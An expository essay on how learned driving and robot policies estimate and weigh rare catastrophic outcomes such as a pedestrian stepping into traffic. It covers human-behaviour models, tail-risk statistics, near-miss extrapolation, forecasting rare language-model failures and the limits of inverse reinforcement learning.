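# How learned policies should treat rare catastrophic outcomes, and whether a machine should assume people avoid stepping into traffic

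## The problem, shown by a person standing at the kerb

A learned policy is a rule that maps what a machine observes to what it does, and it is fitted to data instead of written by hand. Engineers build such policies for self-driving cars and other robots, and much of the data is recorded human behaviour. Competent people avoid catastrophes, so the data contain almost none. The engineers must still estimate how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and decide how much ordinary usefulness the machine should give up to guard against it.

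A car travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly 14 metres every second, and a person standing at the kerb could be in front of it in about a second. Nearly everyone stays put. Drivers count on that, and city traffic would slow to walking pace if they didn't. IEEE (2022), the engineering association, used the same scene to introduce IEEE 2846, its standard on the assumptions that automated vehicles should make about other road users. It asked whether a driver would expect the pedestrian to jump suddenly into the road or go by what experience suggests. Austrian law lets human drivers, like all other road users, trust others to obey the traffic rules (JUSLINE, *§ 3 StVO 1960*). This trust does not extend to children, people with a white cane or an obvious physical impairment, or anyone whose conduct shows that they cannot judge the danger.

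### How a machine learns from drivers

Demonstrations are recorded human behaviour from which a machine learns. Imitation learning trains a policy to do what the demonstrator did in the same situation, so with a person at the kerb it holds 50 km/h because the recorded drivers did. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the drivers' motives. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) defines IRL as finding a reward function, a scheme of rewards and penalties, under which the expert's policy would have been the best one. A planner can then choose actions that score well under that function. A car may also have a human model, the part of the system that predicts what other people will do.

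### The break-even probability

A few illustrative numbers show what the decision to slow down depends on. Suppose the car drops from 50 to 30 km/h for 125 metres. The stretch then takes 15 seconds instead of 9, and the 6 lost seconds, at 30 dollars an hour, cost 0.05 dollars. Call it a step-out when a pedestrian enters the path of a car that is too close to stop comfortably, and suppose that slowing averts 5 million dollars of harm per step-out. Slowing pays when

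probability of a step-out × 5,000,000 dollars > 0.05 dollars,

that is, once a step-out is likelier than 1 in 100 million.

The inputs are round numbers with some basis in published values. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists a federal value of travel time of 29.15 dollars an hour per vehicle for all purposes. The current update of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) values a statistical life at 14.2 million dollars. At that rate, five million dollars is the value of cutting the chance of death after a step-out by about 35 percentage points, ignoring injuries.

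That is probably generous for an adult. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, estimated from 202 crashes that a pedestrian struck at 50 km/h has a 10% chance of dying. A meta-analysis of 20 studies, *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (2019), gives higher risks of 10% at 37 km/h and 50% at 59 km/h, which imply about 28% at 50 km/h. If slowing prevented every one of these deaths, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 28 million using the American estimate and 1 in 80 million using the meta-analysis. Counting serious injuries moves both towards 1 in 100 million, since Monfort and Mueller estimate a 50% chance of serious or fatal injury at 49 km/h. The meta-analysis also reports signs of publication bias, so its higher estimates are somewhat suspect. Even so, the disagreement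 over severity changes the threshold by a factor of only about three, while driving records are far too small to measure a probability of 1 in 100 million at all.

The break-even probability falls quickly as speed rises. On the American curve, a struck pedestrian's chance of death rises from 10% at 50 km/h to 50% at 68 km/h. Counting only deaths, this lowers the break-even probability from 1 in 28 million to about 1 in 140 million. A faster car is also less likely to stop in time for someone who steps out, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

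A single slowdown benefits everyone at the kerb, so with twenty people there, slowing is worthwhile if each has more than a 1 in 2 billion chance of stepping out. Delays to traffic behind the car raise the threshold. If ten vehicles each lose the same six seconds, the threshold for a lone pedestrian rises to 1 in 10 million.

A child changes the calculation mainly by raising the probability of harm. If one child in 10,000 ran out, the expected harm would be 500 dollars per pass against five cents of time, and no plausible change to the other inputs would reverse the answer. Austria's Supreme Court (OGH, 1970) reached a similar result without calculating expected harm. It held that no driver may trust children to behave correctly in traffic, and that a driver who approaches children walking at the road's edge must slow almost to walking pace; 40 km/h is too fast. But it later ruled that a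 driver need not generally expect a child to jump out unforeseen from a hedge or a gateway (OGH, 1974).

The monetary value of a child's death is less settled than the duty to slow down. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission set the value of a minor's life at twice an adult's in 2024 and withdrew that guidance in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. Doubling the harm would only move the break-even probability to 1 in 200 million. The physical severity is also uncertain, because Monfort and Mueller excluded everyone aged 15 or younger, and a bonnet of a given height injures a shorter body differently.

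### Where the assumption enters

In a human model, the assumption that people avoid stepping into traffic takes the form of a probability that an engineer can look up. The most common way to compute it while allowing for human error, according to *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), is a formula that goes back to work by Luce in 1959 and by Ziebart and colleagues in 2010. This is the noisily rational model:

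P(action) = exp(beta × value of the action) ÷ sum of exp(beta × value) over all available actions.

P(action), the probability that the person takes that action next, is proportional to exp(beta × value). An action's value is what the person stands to gain overall by taking it now and acting well afterwards, with losses counted as negative. The exponential function, exp, makes every result positive and turns equal differences in value into equal ratios of probability. Dividing by the sum over all the actions makes the probabilities add up to one. Beta sets how strongly the probabilities favour better actions. At zero every action is equally likely, and as beta grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats beta as a measure of how well the model explains the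 person being observed, and lowers it when the person moves in ways the model did not predict.

If the person at the kerb can only stay or step out, the probability of stepping out depends only on beta times the gap in value between the two actions. It equals the break-even of 1 in 100 million when that product is about 18.4. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) still uses the formula, and in its running example of a shopper in a grocery store, beta can be 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. If the gap in value at the kerb were 20, the probability of stepping out would be 1 in 10 trillion with a beta of 1.5, 1 in 22,000 with a beta of 0.5, and 12% with a beta of 0.1. Only a beta of 1.5 would put the probability below the break-even, although the person has the same reasons to stay in all three cases.

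The value function matters as much as beta. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person in a room with a small drone wants to reach a destination by the shortest path and does not react to the robot. An engineer who used that value function for a street would predict that somebody with an errand on the far side walks straight into the road. The modelled person avoids traffic only if the engineer adds a penalty for being hit. The list of available actions also affects the prediction. *LESS is More* (2020) uses a choice of routes to explain that the formula gives an option more total probability when the engineer lists more variants of it. If the engineer splits stepping out into three directions of equal value, the predicted risk nearly triples, though nothing about the person has changed.

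With IRL, the assumed probability of a step-out affects the inferred penalty for hitting someone. A driver who passes the kerb at 50 km/h, and who weighs time as in the example, shows only that the probability of a step-out times the harm comes to less than five cents. Her behaviour fits a probability of 1 in a billion and a harm of 40 million dollars, but it also fits 1 in a million and 40,000 dollars. An engineer who starts IRL from an exaggerated probability will therefore infer a penalty that is far too small. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) explains that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, which makes it hard to tell an outcome such as injuring a person from one that is merely undesirable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) adds that expert demonstrations alone cannot show an intention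 to avoid dangerous situations.

A policy trained to imitate drivers need not contain a probability that someone will step out or a penalty for hitting them. It holds its speed past the kerb because drivers did. Drivers did so because people stay put, but the data don't include that reason. Outside a bar at closing time, the policy will slow down only if the recorded drivers slowed down in places that looked similar. The record also lacks the seconds after someone steps out, so the policy has no example of what to do then. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* warns that an imitator's errors compound once it leaves the situations its demonstrators were in. Engineers have also used imitation to train models of humans, including walking pedestrians, and the assumption that people stay out of traffic is implicit in those models' predictions.

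### Three questions that run together

Arguments about the kerb mix up how often people step out, how bad it is when they do, and what a machine should do when nobody knows either. This is partly because a planner that multiplies probability by harm slows down just as much when an engineer doubles the probability as when she doubles the harm. In other situations the two changes lead to different driving. A larger penalty for hitting people makes the car more careful around all of them. An inflated probability of stepping out is a false prediction, and it may lead the car to steer towards the kerb to pass behind a pedestrian who is still standing there.

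Frequency is a matter of fact, although it varies with the street, the hour and the person. Severity is partly a medical question and partly a question of how to value harm. The US Coast Guard explains that a value of 13.2 million dollars for a life reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks, such as 132 dollars for a risk of 1 in 100,000, and does not mean that a particular life is worth that sum. In the same document, it tells economists not to treat such figures as the sole test of whether a regulation is justified.

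More measurement of injuries will not settle which decision rule to use under ignorance. Multiplying probability by harm requires both numbers, but a designer can instead cap the probability of a collision, as Fisac and colleagues did at 1% for their drone. They leave the acceptable level to the system's designers or operators. Their cap is a million times the break-even probability at the kerb, and it is tolerable, if at all, because a small drone flying at 0.25 metres a second does little damage. *Learning with catastrophes*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, proposes a stricter rule, reserving the word catastrophe for events that must never occur. Its example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. It is sensible to forbid this outright, because a car can refrain from doing it. But if the rule covered every collision with a pedestrian,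 however unlikely, the car could not pass anyone at the kerb.

### Typical behaviour or rare harm

A machine that models what people typically do will predict that the person stays at the kerb, and it will be right almost every time. This approach also keeps the machine usable. Ruling out serious harm to anyone physically able to step out would require driving at roughly walking pace, at which a 5 km trip takes an hour, compared with 6 minutes at 50 km/h or 10 minutes at 30. Fisac and colleagues call this the trade-off between safety and liveness, meaning the robot's ability to get on with its task. If the human model gives some probability to a wide range of positions, a robot that must avoid them all can hardly move. IEEE likewise calls for assumptions that keep a vehicle safe without constraining it unnecessarily. Other people also have to predict the car. The driver behind does not expect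 it to brake for someone standing still, and a pedestrian may take the slowing as an invitation to cross.

However, a passenger can make up six lost seconds, while a death is irreversible, like that of the pedestrian whom an Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The break-even sum also adds the time saved and the risk as if they belonged to one person, although the people in the car gain the time and the person at the kerb bears the risk. Older pedestrians bear more of that risk. In Monfort and Mueller's data, the odds of serious injury rose by about 3% with each year of age.

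One driver's experience is a poor guide to this risk, because a learned policy runs in many cars at once. A driver who passes 100 people at the kerb every day would encounter a 1-in-100-million event about once in 2,700 years. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each passing that many people, would encounter one about every ten days.

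## What demonstrations reveal about how often rare harm occurs

The most direct way to learn how often pedestrians step out is to count. Suppose cars pass people at the kerb n times and nobody steps out. If p is the probability of a step-out per pass, and the passes are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

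p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If no harm occurs in n passes, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million clean passes, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 330,000. Ruling out a rate above the break-even of 1 in 100 million takes 300 million clean passes, or 30 days of driving by the fleet of 100,000 cars.

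The fleet's 30 days are a best case because they assume no one steps out. If the true rate were just below the break-even rate, 300 million passes would include at least one step-out about 95% of the time, and a single step-out raises the requirement to 474 million passes. For an even chance of seeing no step-outs, the true rate must be as low as 1 in 430 million.

The count also combines all kerbs. Suppose one pass in 1,000 takes place outside a bar at closing time, where the rate is 1 in a million, and the rate everywhere else is negligible. The fleet's overall rate is then 1 in a billion, well below the break-even, but the rate outside the bar is 100 times the break-even. To show that the rate in such places is below the break-even, the fleet would need 300 million clean passes outside bars at closing time, which would take 82 years. Police records cover far more driving than any fleet,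 but they omit passes on which nothing happened and most step-outs that end without a collision.

Other industries set targets that are even harder to verify by counting failures. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites a threshold for aircraft of one failure in a billion flight hours, which would take 3 billion failure-free hours to confirm. The paper calls for developers to prove statistically that a system's remaining risk is below a chosen limit. It also warns that simulated tests can understate the risk when the simulator differs from the real world.

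### Why training barely responds to the tail

A human model trained on the same passes faces a further difficulty. Engineers commonly train such models on log loss, where the penalty for each observation is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. The unit is the nat. If the true rate is p and the model's rate is q, the expected extra penalty for being wrong is

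p × ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)).

If the true rate of harm is 1 in 10 million and a model puts it at 1 in a billion, the model loses 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ nats per observation. Harmful outcomes add 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ to the expected loss, and harmless ones subtract about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. A model that expects 51% of waiting pedestrians to turn left, when 50% do, loses 2 × 10⁻⁴ nats. Correcting this one-point error improves the training score over 500 times as much as correcting the hundredfold error in the rate of harm.

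At the kerb, however, the more serious mistake receives the smaller penalty. If each step-out causes 5 million dollars of harm, the true expected harm is 50 cents per pass, ten times the cost of slowing down. The model's estimate is half a cent, so a planner that relies on it will not slow down.

The penalty is also larger for overestimates. A model that overestimates the rate by a factor of 100, putting it at 1 in 100,000, loses 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ nats per observation, 26 times as much as one that underestimates it by the same factor. These losses are averages over many data sets. When the true rate is 1 in 10 million, a single set of a million passes has a 90% chance of containing no step-out. The model that puts the rate at 1 in a billion fits such a set better than one with the correct rate, so more thorough training would not help.

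Liu and Feng (2022) named the general problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. The curse is that the events of interest are so infrequent that most of the available data carry little information about them, and the amount of data needed grows dramatically as the events become rarer. Their mathematical argument concerns the gradient, the average over training samples that determines how each training step adjusts a network. They divide the samples into ordinary ones, whose contributions average out to zero, and critical ones, which supply all the useful signal. Individual ordinary samples still make nonzero contributions, which add noise to the gradient.

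Suppose the squared size of a sample's contribution to the gradient has the same average among critical and ordinary samples. Critical samples, which make up a share ρ of the total, then account for only a share ρ of the summed squares. The gradient's variance over all samples is therefore at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the ordinary samples contributed zero. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger, so an engineer needs at least a million times as many samples for the same precision. He and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but the theorem gives growth in inverse proportion to the share of critical samples, which is exponential only if one measures rarity in powers of ten.

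Liu and Feng defend the assumption of equal sizes mainly for the start of training, when a network's random initial settings make all contributions equally erratic. The assumption fails for a model that already predicts ordinary passes well. In the simplest case, a model with one adjustable number for the rate of step-outs, an ordinary pass contributes next to nothing, so leaving ordinary passes out removes almost no noise. The signal is still weak. If the true rate is 1 in 10 million and the model estimates 1 in a billion, the contributions have a standard deviation about 3,200 times their mean. Bringing the noise down to the size of the signal then takes about 10 million passes, which is also the average number needed to see one step-out.

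Rarity also makes dangerous scenes hard to recognise. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the situations in which an automated system would fail. They explain that when safe cases outnumber failures by more than a million to one, a network can hardly catch most failures without raising false alarms. At that ratio, even a detector that finds every failure and misjudges only one safe case in 10,000 raises about 100 false alarms for each real failure. Yang and colleagues suggest training on batches with equal numbers of failures and safe cases. This strengthens the training signal, but the batches no longer reflect how often failures occur.

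### A test on motorway drivers

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, measured how well common models of human movement predict its rarest cases. Planners use these models to define a region around a person's expected path and keep the robot out of it. The designer accepts some probability, delta, that the person will leave this region during a stated period, here ten seconds of driving. With a delta of 1 in 1,000, this happens about once every three hours. Cheng and colleagues used American crash statistics to estimate that the equivalent figure for human drivers is below 1 in 10 million, and they argue that robots near people need a delta of 1 in 100 million or less. The lowest delta they found in published planners was 1 in 1,000, and the lowest among planners that used the noisily rational model was 1 in 100.

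Their data came from highD, a collection of vehicle trajectories that drones filmed above German motorways. They cut the recordings into ten-second pieces. Each model received the first two seconds and the positions and speeds of surrounding cars as the situation, and had to predict the behaviour in the remaining eight seconds. They made the task easier in three ways. For every test trajectory, they made sure the training data included others that were within two feet of it over the first two seconds and had similar traffic around them, so no model had to generalise to an unfamiliar scene. They told each model which lane the driver was heading for. They also counted a prediction as wrong only if the car left the bound within two seconds, because real planners revise their plans constantly.

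Even so, the models underestimated how often rare deviations occur. A Gaussian model, which assumes that deviations from the expected path follow a bell curve, was roughly accurate down to a delta of 0.01. Below that, cars left the predicted region far more often than the model predicted. Mixtures of two, three or four Gaussians, meant to capture distinct intentions, did no better at low delta. The noisily rational model had the same problem because Cheng and colleagues gave it a value function that rewards closeness to the best path, which reduces its formula to a Gaussian.

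More training data does not fix a model that assumes the wrong distribution. Cheng and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to 10,000 artificial data points, and it predicted rare cases well when the points followed a bell curve. When they added unevenly distributed noise, rare cases occurred about ten times as often as the model predicted, and more training points made no difference. Wider bounds can also make a planner too cautious. On the motorway, the Gaussian region for a delta of about 1 in 10 million extended into the neighbouring lanes, so a planner that kept out of it could hardly drive alongside another car.

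Quantile regression looks for the smallest region that contains all but a fraction delta of the training trajectories, without assuming a shape. It worked better than the Gaussian when delta was above 0.1 but deteriorated quickly below that, because hardly any trajectories then lie outside the region to show where its edge should be. Cheng and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and recorded the smallest delta at which the predictions were still accurate. It shrank in proportion to the data, with a nearly perfect linear fit (r² = 0.995) that held on different motorways. If the trend continues, reaching a delta of 1 in 100 million would take trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. All cars and trucks in the United States covered about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

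The rule of three would suggest only 300 million ten-second pieces of motorway driving, or roughly 90 million kilometres, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the projection. The rule only checks one fixed rate, whereas the quantile model has to learn where the boundary lies in every kind of traffic.

Cheng and colleagues argue that no cleverer method would escape the trend. They cite a theoretical lower bound on the number of examples N that a learner needs to bring its error down to delta:

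N = Ω((1/delta) × ln(1/delta) + VCdim/delta).

The symbol Ω means that N grows at least this fast, up to a constant. VCdim, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how many different patterns the model can fit. For flexible models the second term dominates, which matches the linear trend in the motorway data. But bounds of this kind describe the hardest possible distribution for a learner that has no information beyond its examples. People at the kerb may be an easier case, and an engineer usually knows something about them already.

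The study is also limited as evidence about pedestrians at the kerb because it covered cars on motorways. Lanes and inertia restrict what a driver can do in two seconds, while a pedestrian can change direction within a step. The study counted violations rather than collisions, and a car that strays from its predicted region usually hits nobody. A planner's collision rate can therefore be lower than the delta of its predictions. The gap is small at the kerb, because a step-out by definition leaves the car too little room to stop comfortably.

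Better neural networks do not necessarily change this result. Cheng and colleagues distinguish the part of a predictor that finds the likely path from the part that describes deviations from it, and most of the networks they reviewed still described deviations with a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians. A newer predictor avoids that failure if it uses a distribution with a more accurate shape. It still needs trillions of kilometres of data unless it also draws on knowledge from outside the recorded trajectories, such as the contracts about how road users behave that Cheng and colleagues propose.

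### Extrapolating from near misses

The main reply to this is that engineers can learn from near misses instead of waiting for people to step out in front of cars. People put a foot off the kerb and pull back, or cross with a second to spare, far more often than they end up in front of a car that cannot stop. Liu and Feng recommend training on near misses as well as crashes, because a policy has to learn what went right as well as what went wrong. They also point out that much of a crash recording is uninformative, since nothing dangerous happens until somebody makes the critical move.

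Extreme-value theory supplies the mathematics for getting from near misses to the harm itself. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) compares its role to that of the central limit theorem, which explains why averages tend towards a bell curve. Under weak conditions, the observations that exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like. If y is the distance beyond the threshold, then

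P(exceeding the threshold by more than y, once above it) ≈ (1 + shape × y ÷ scale)^(−1 ÷ shape).

The scale parameter stretches the tail, and the shape parameter determines how quickly it thins out. When the shape is zero, the tail declines exponentially. A positive shape gives a heavier tail, in which extremes are more common, and a negative shape gives a tail that ends at a fixed point.

An invented example shows how much this can help at the kerb. Suppose engineers score each pass by how close it came to a step-out, 1,000 passes in a million exceed the near-miss threshold, and a step-out lies 11.5 scale units beyond that threshold. If the shape parameter is zero, one near miss in 100,000 would go that far, so step-outs would occur in 1 in 100 million passes, which is the break-even rate.

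But the engineers have to estimate the shape from their 1,000 near misses. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the standard error of such an estimate as approximately (1 + shape) ÷ √k for k observations above the threshold. Here, the 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.06. A shape of 0.06 implies a step-out rate of 1 in 6 million, and a shape of −0.06 implies 1 in 300 billion. Even the higher rate is about 19 times lower than the bound from counting a million clean passes, so the near misses are informative, but they aren't enough to decide whether to slow down.

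More near misses would narrow the range quickly. With 38,000 of them, from 38 million passes, the uncertainty in the tail's shape falls to 0.01 and the implied rate lies within a factor of about two of the break-even. Counting step-outs would take hundreds of millions of passes to do as well, so extrapolation needs far less data, provided the tail keeps its assumed form all the way out to the step-out.

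Zhou's own experiments show that small samples can mislead. He scored the toxicity of a language model's responses to normal inputs and to inputs with random noise added. With 2,000 prompts per condition, and thus only 100 scores above the threshold, the estimated shape of the distribution differed by 0.28 between conditions. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The smaller samples had passed a standard test of whether the distribution fits the data. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 requires at least 1,570 observations above the threshold in each condition, and detecting one of 0.05 requires about 6,300.

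The choice of score also affects the estimated tail. The toxicity scores ran from 0 to 1, and fitted on that scale the tails looked extremely heavy, with shape parameters of about 0.9 to 1.2. When Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the shape parameters were near zero or slightly below and the fit improved. Scores for near misses can cause a similar problem. For example, the time to spare before a collision cannot fall below zero, and an engineer who uses its reciprocal instead will get a different tail from the same pedestrian data.

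A more basic reason for doubt is that the people who cause near misses may differ from those who step out in front of cars, in which case even perfect statistics on near misses may reveal little about step-outs. Most people who cross with a second to spare have seen the car and judged the gap, whereas a child running after a ball has done neither.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

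Language models are good for testing such extrapolation because researchers can run them often enough to check a forecast. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked how a developer who has tested a few hundred queries could predict the worst query among tens of thousands. They estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even when no failure has occurred, whereas just recording whether each response was harmful would be of little use, since the answer might be no every time.

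They converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). In the upper tail, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score should fall roughly along a straight line, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to the fraction of interest, such as 1 in 90,000.

In their tests for misuse, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all sample sizes, starting at 100 queries, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

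Fitting a line through the top ten queries still worked better than fitting a curve to all of them. Jones and colleagues compared the line with a log-normal model, which is fitted to the whole distribution and then used to estimate the tail. The log-normal model underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. In forecasts of how often queries would exceed a dangerous level, the log-normal model was off by an average of 3.7 orders of magnitude and the line by 0.8. This comparison is relevant to models of how people behave at the kerb, because training on log loss also fits a model mainly to typical behaviour.

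The straight line is an assumption, because extreme-value theory allows three types of tail and only the Gumbel type gives a line. Jones and colleagues justify it partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and partly by its fit to their data. They also assume that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, and they never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude.

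In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In an example chosen to show a large error, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and forecast the highest risk among 2,050. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the second set was only about eight times as large.

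They trace such errors to several causes. Random variation in the top scores tends to make the forecast too high. A tail that curves away from the line can make it too high or too low. But if the test set lacks a rare kind of input that will turn up later, as with the child with the ball, the forecast will tend to be too low, perhaps far too low, because the line describes only the kinds of input in the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that when common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no forecaster given only the common ones can succeed. They propose retraining the language model until its failures become predictable, which can't be done with pedestrians.

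*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from only 500 responses. The researchers made a deliberately unsafe version of each model, sampled harmful responses from it and corrected for having made them more common. The correction depends on knowing how likely each response is under both versions, which a computer can calculate for a language model, but there is no equivalent calculation for a person at the kerb.

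Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can alter the risk by many orders of magnitude. For one model, a paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful response from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Their forecasts for unseen queries were still accurate, but the test was fairly easy. They randomly divided 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries between the test set and the later set, so nearly every query had versions in both.

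A fleet operator could run a similar check on pedestrians by using one month of near misses to forecast the closest call of the coming year. A good result would support the forecast for the kinds of people and places that appeared in that month, but it would provide little evidence about a kind of step-out so rare that it appeared in neither period. The operator also sees each pedestrian act only once, whereas Jones and colleagues could put the same query to a model hundreds of times and measure the risk directly. The operator has to use a near-miss score instead, and only step-outs can confirm whether that score ranks people by their real chance of stepping out.

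## What careful behaviour reveals about how bad an unseen outcome is

A planner multiplies the rate of step-outs by the harm of one. Even if it has the exact rate, it still needs the harm, which an engineer who uses IRL hopes to infer from how people drive. Suppose a driver knows that the rate at the kerb outside the bar is 1 in a million, and slows from 50 to 30 km/h. If slowing costs her five cents of time, she must put the harm above 50,000 dollars. She would slow down in the same way if she put it at 5 million or 5 billion dollars. Once a penalty is large enough to make people avoid an outcome, increasing it doesn't change their behaviour, so IRL cannot distinguish a catastrophe from a much smaller harm.

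### Why behaviour leaves the penalty open

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that Ng and Russell, who introduced IRL, had already recognised that behaviour cannot identify a person's exact reward function. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good.

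Watching careful people cannot distinguish a very bad outcome from a far worse one, even if those people sometimes make mistakes. In the noisily rational model, people sometimes choose the worse action, and how often they do so depends on beta times the gap in value. Suppose beta is 1 and somebody walks past a cliff edge 10,000 times without stepping off. By the rule of three, the chance of stepping off is below 3 in 10,000, so the gap in value is larger than about 8. Showing that it is larger than 20 would take about 1.5 billion passes without a fall. At a gap of 100, the walker would step off once in about 10⁴³ passes, so no record could distinguish a gap of 100 from one of 1,000.

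Knowing every probability exactly would still not settle the matter. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the reward functions that produce a given noisily rational policy. With beta set to 1 and the time index left out, it is

reward for action a in situation s = ln P(a in s) − discount × expected V(next situation) + V(s).

V can be any function that assigns a value to each situation, and every choice of V gives a different reward function that produces the same behaviour. For example, an engineer could make lying at the foot of the cliff 1,000 points worse, add a matching bonus for the step that leads there, and still predict the same walk.

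Nobody believes in such a bonus, and engineers usually exclude it by assumption. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes this as the common response, in which researchers add assumptions until only one reward function fits the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead works with the set of feasible reward functions.

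More varied observations can also narrow the range of possible reward functions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers two agents who share a quadratic reward function but face different dynamics or discount the future differently. Under a further condition, their combined behaviour determines the reward function up to a constant. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* adds that a learner can identify a fully rational person's reward if it can set that person a series of tasks, though the general problem is impossible to solve. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* proposes watching people while they are still learning, so they need not be experts. These approaches are hard to apply to drivers near pedestrians, because researchers cannot set tasks that put pedestrians in danger or rely on collisions by beginners for data.

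### Carefulness as an action with a price

Hanslope and Aitchison draw on a different kind of evidence, which is that people move more carefully when they know an accident would be disastrous. Young animals learn to fear a predator by watching a parent's reaction, without seeing the predator kill anything. A robot might likewise learn from an operator who slows it down near a person.

The two researchers tested this in a gridworld, a simple game on a four-by-six board. A cliff runs along one edge, with a goal at the end of it. Falling off the cliff ends the game with a very large penalty, reaching the goal ends it with a medium reward, and each move carries a small penalty. The player chooses a direction and a level of carefulness, c. The piece moves as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c) and otherwise in a random direction, and the penalty for a move rises in proportion to c.

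A one-step simplification shows how the choice of c reveals the penalty. Suppose each level of carefulness costs k and every slip causes a loss L. The player's expected cost is then

k × c + L × 2^(−c).

A little more care adds cost at a rate of k and reduces the expected loss at a rate of L × ln 2 × 2^(−c). At the best level the two rates are equal, so

L = k × 2^c ÷ ln 2.

With k = 1, a player who chooses c = 5 reveals a loss of about 46, and one who chooses c = 10 reveals a loss of about 1,477. Care therefore grows only with the logarithm of the loss. An outcome 1,000 times worse leads the player to choose ten more levels of care. An observer who misreads c by one level gets L wrong by a factor of two.

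If the player can choose only whole levels, each level corresponds to a range of losses. Level 5 is best for any loss between 32 and 64, and level 10 for any loss between 1,024 and 2,048. The top level's range has no upper limit. On a scale that ends at 14, level 14 is best for every loss above 16,384, so the original ambiguity returns. L also includes everything else the player forfeits by falling, such as the reward at the goal.

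In the experiment, a computer worked out the best policy for 14 levels of carefulness and played 100 games from random starting squares. From these games, IRL correctly inferred how bad falling was. One author then played 10 games on a keyboard, holding a key down for longer to move more carefully. The rewards inferred from his games varied considerably, but they still showed that falling was very bad. As a baseline, Hanslope and Aitchison gave 10,000 games without carefulness to a method by Kim and colleagues that is guaranteed to find the right reward given unlimited data. It found the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty, probably because it needed far more games.

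The contrast between 10 games and 10,000 is less impressive than it sounds, because the comparison changes the game as well as the method. The piece in the baseline always moved as intended, so its player had no slips to guard against. For the computer's games, the IRL program searched for rewards that made the chosen actions better than the alternatives by the widest possible margin, with a maximum of 1,000. Part of the severity it found may come from those settings. The program also had exact values for the penalty on carefulness and for how much each level helped, which nobody has for a driver.

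The players also knew the rules and how bad a fall was. The experiment therefore shows, on a board of 24 squares, that careful behaviour can pass on what the demonstrator already knows about severity. It does not test whether drivers have such knowledge.

### Reading a driver's speed

Hanslope and Aitchison suggest that future work could use the speed of people's actions as a proxy for carefulness. With drivers, the natural choice is the speed of the car. At 30 dollars an hour, covering the 125 metres past the kerb at v km/h costs 3.75 ÷ v dollars of time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every reduction of 5 km/h halves the expected harm. If E is the probability of a step-out times the harm it would cause at 50 km/h, a driver who weighs both costs minimises

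3.75 ÷ v + E × 2^(−(50 − v) ÷ 5).

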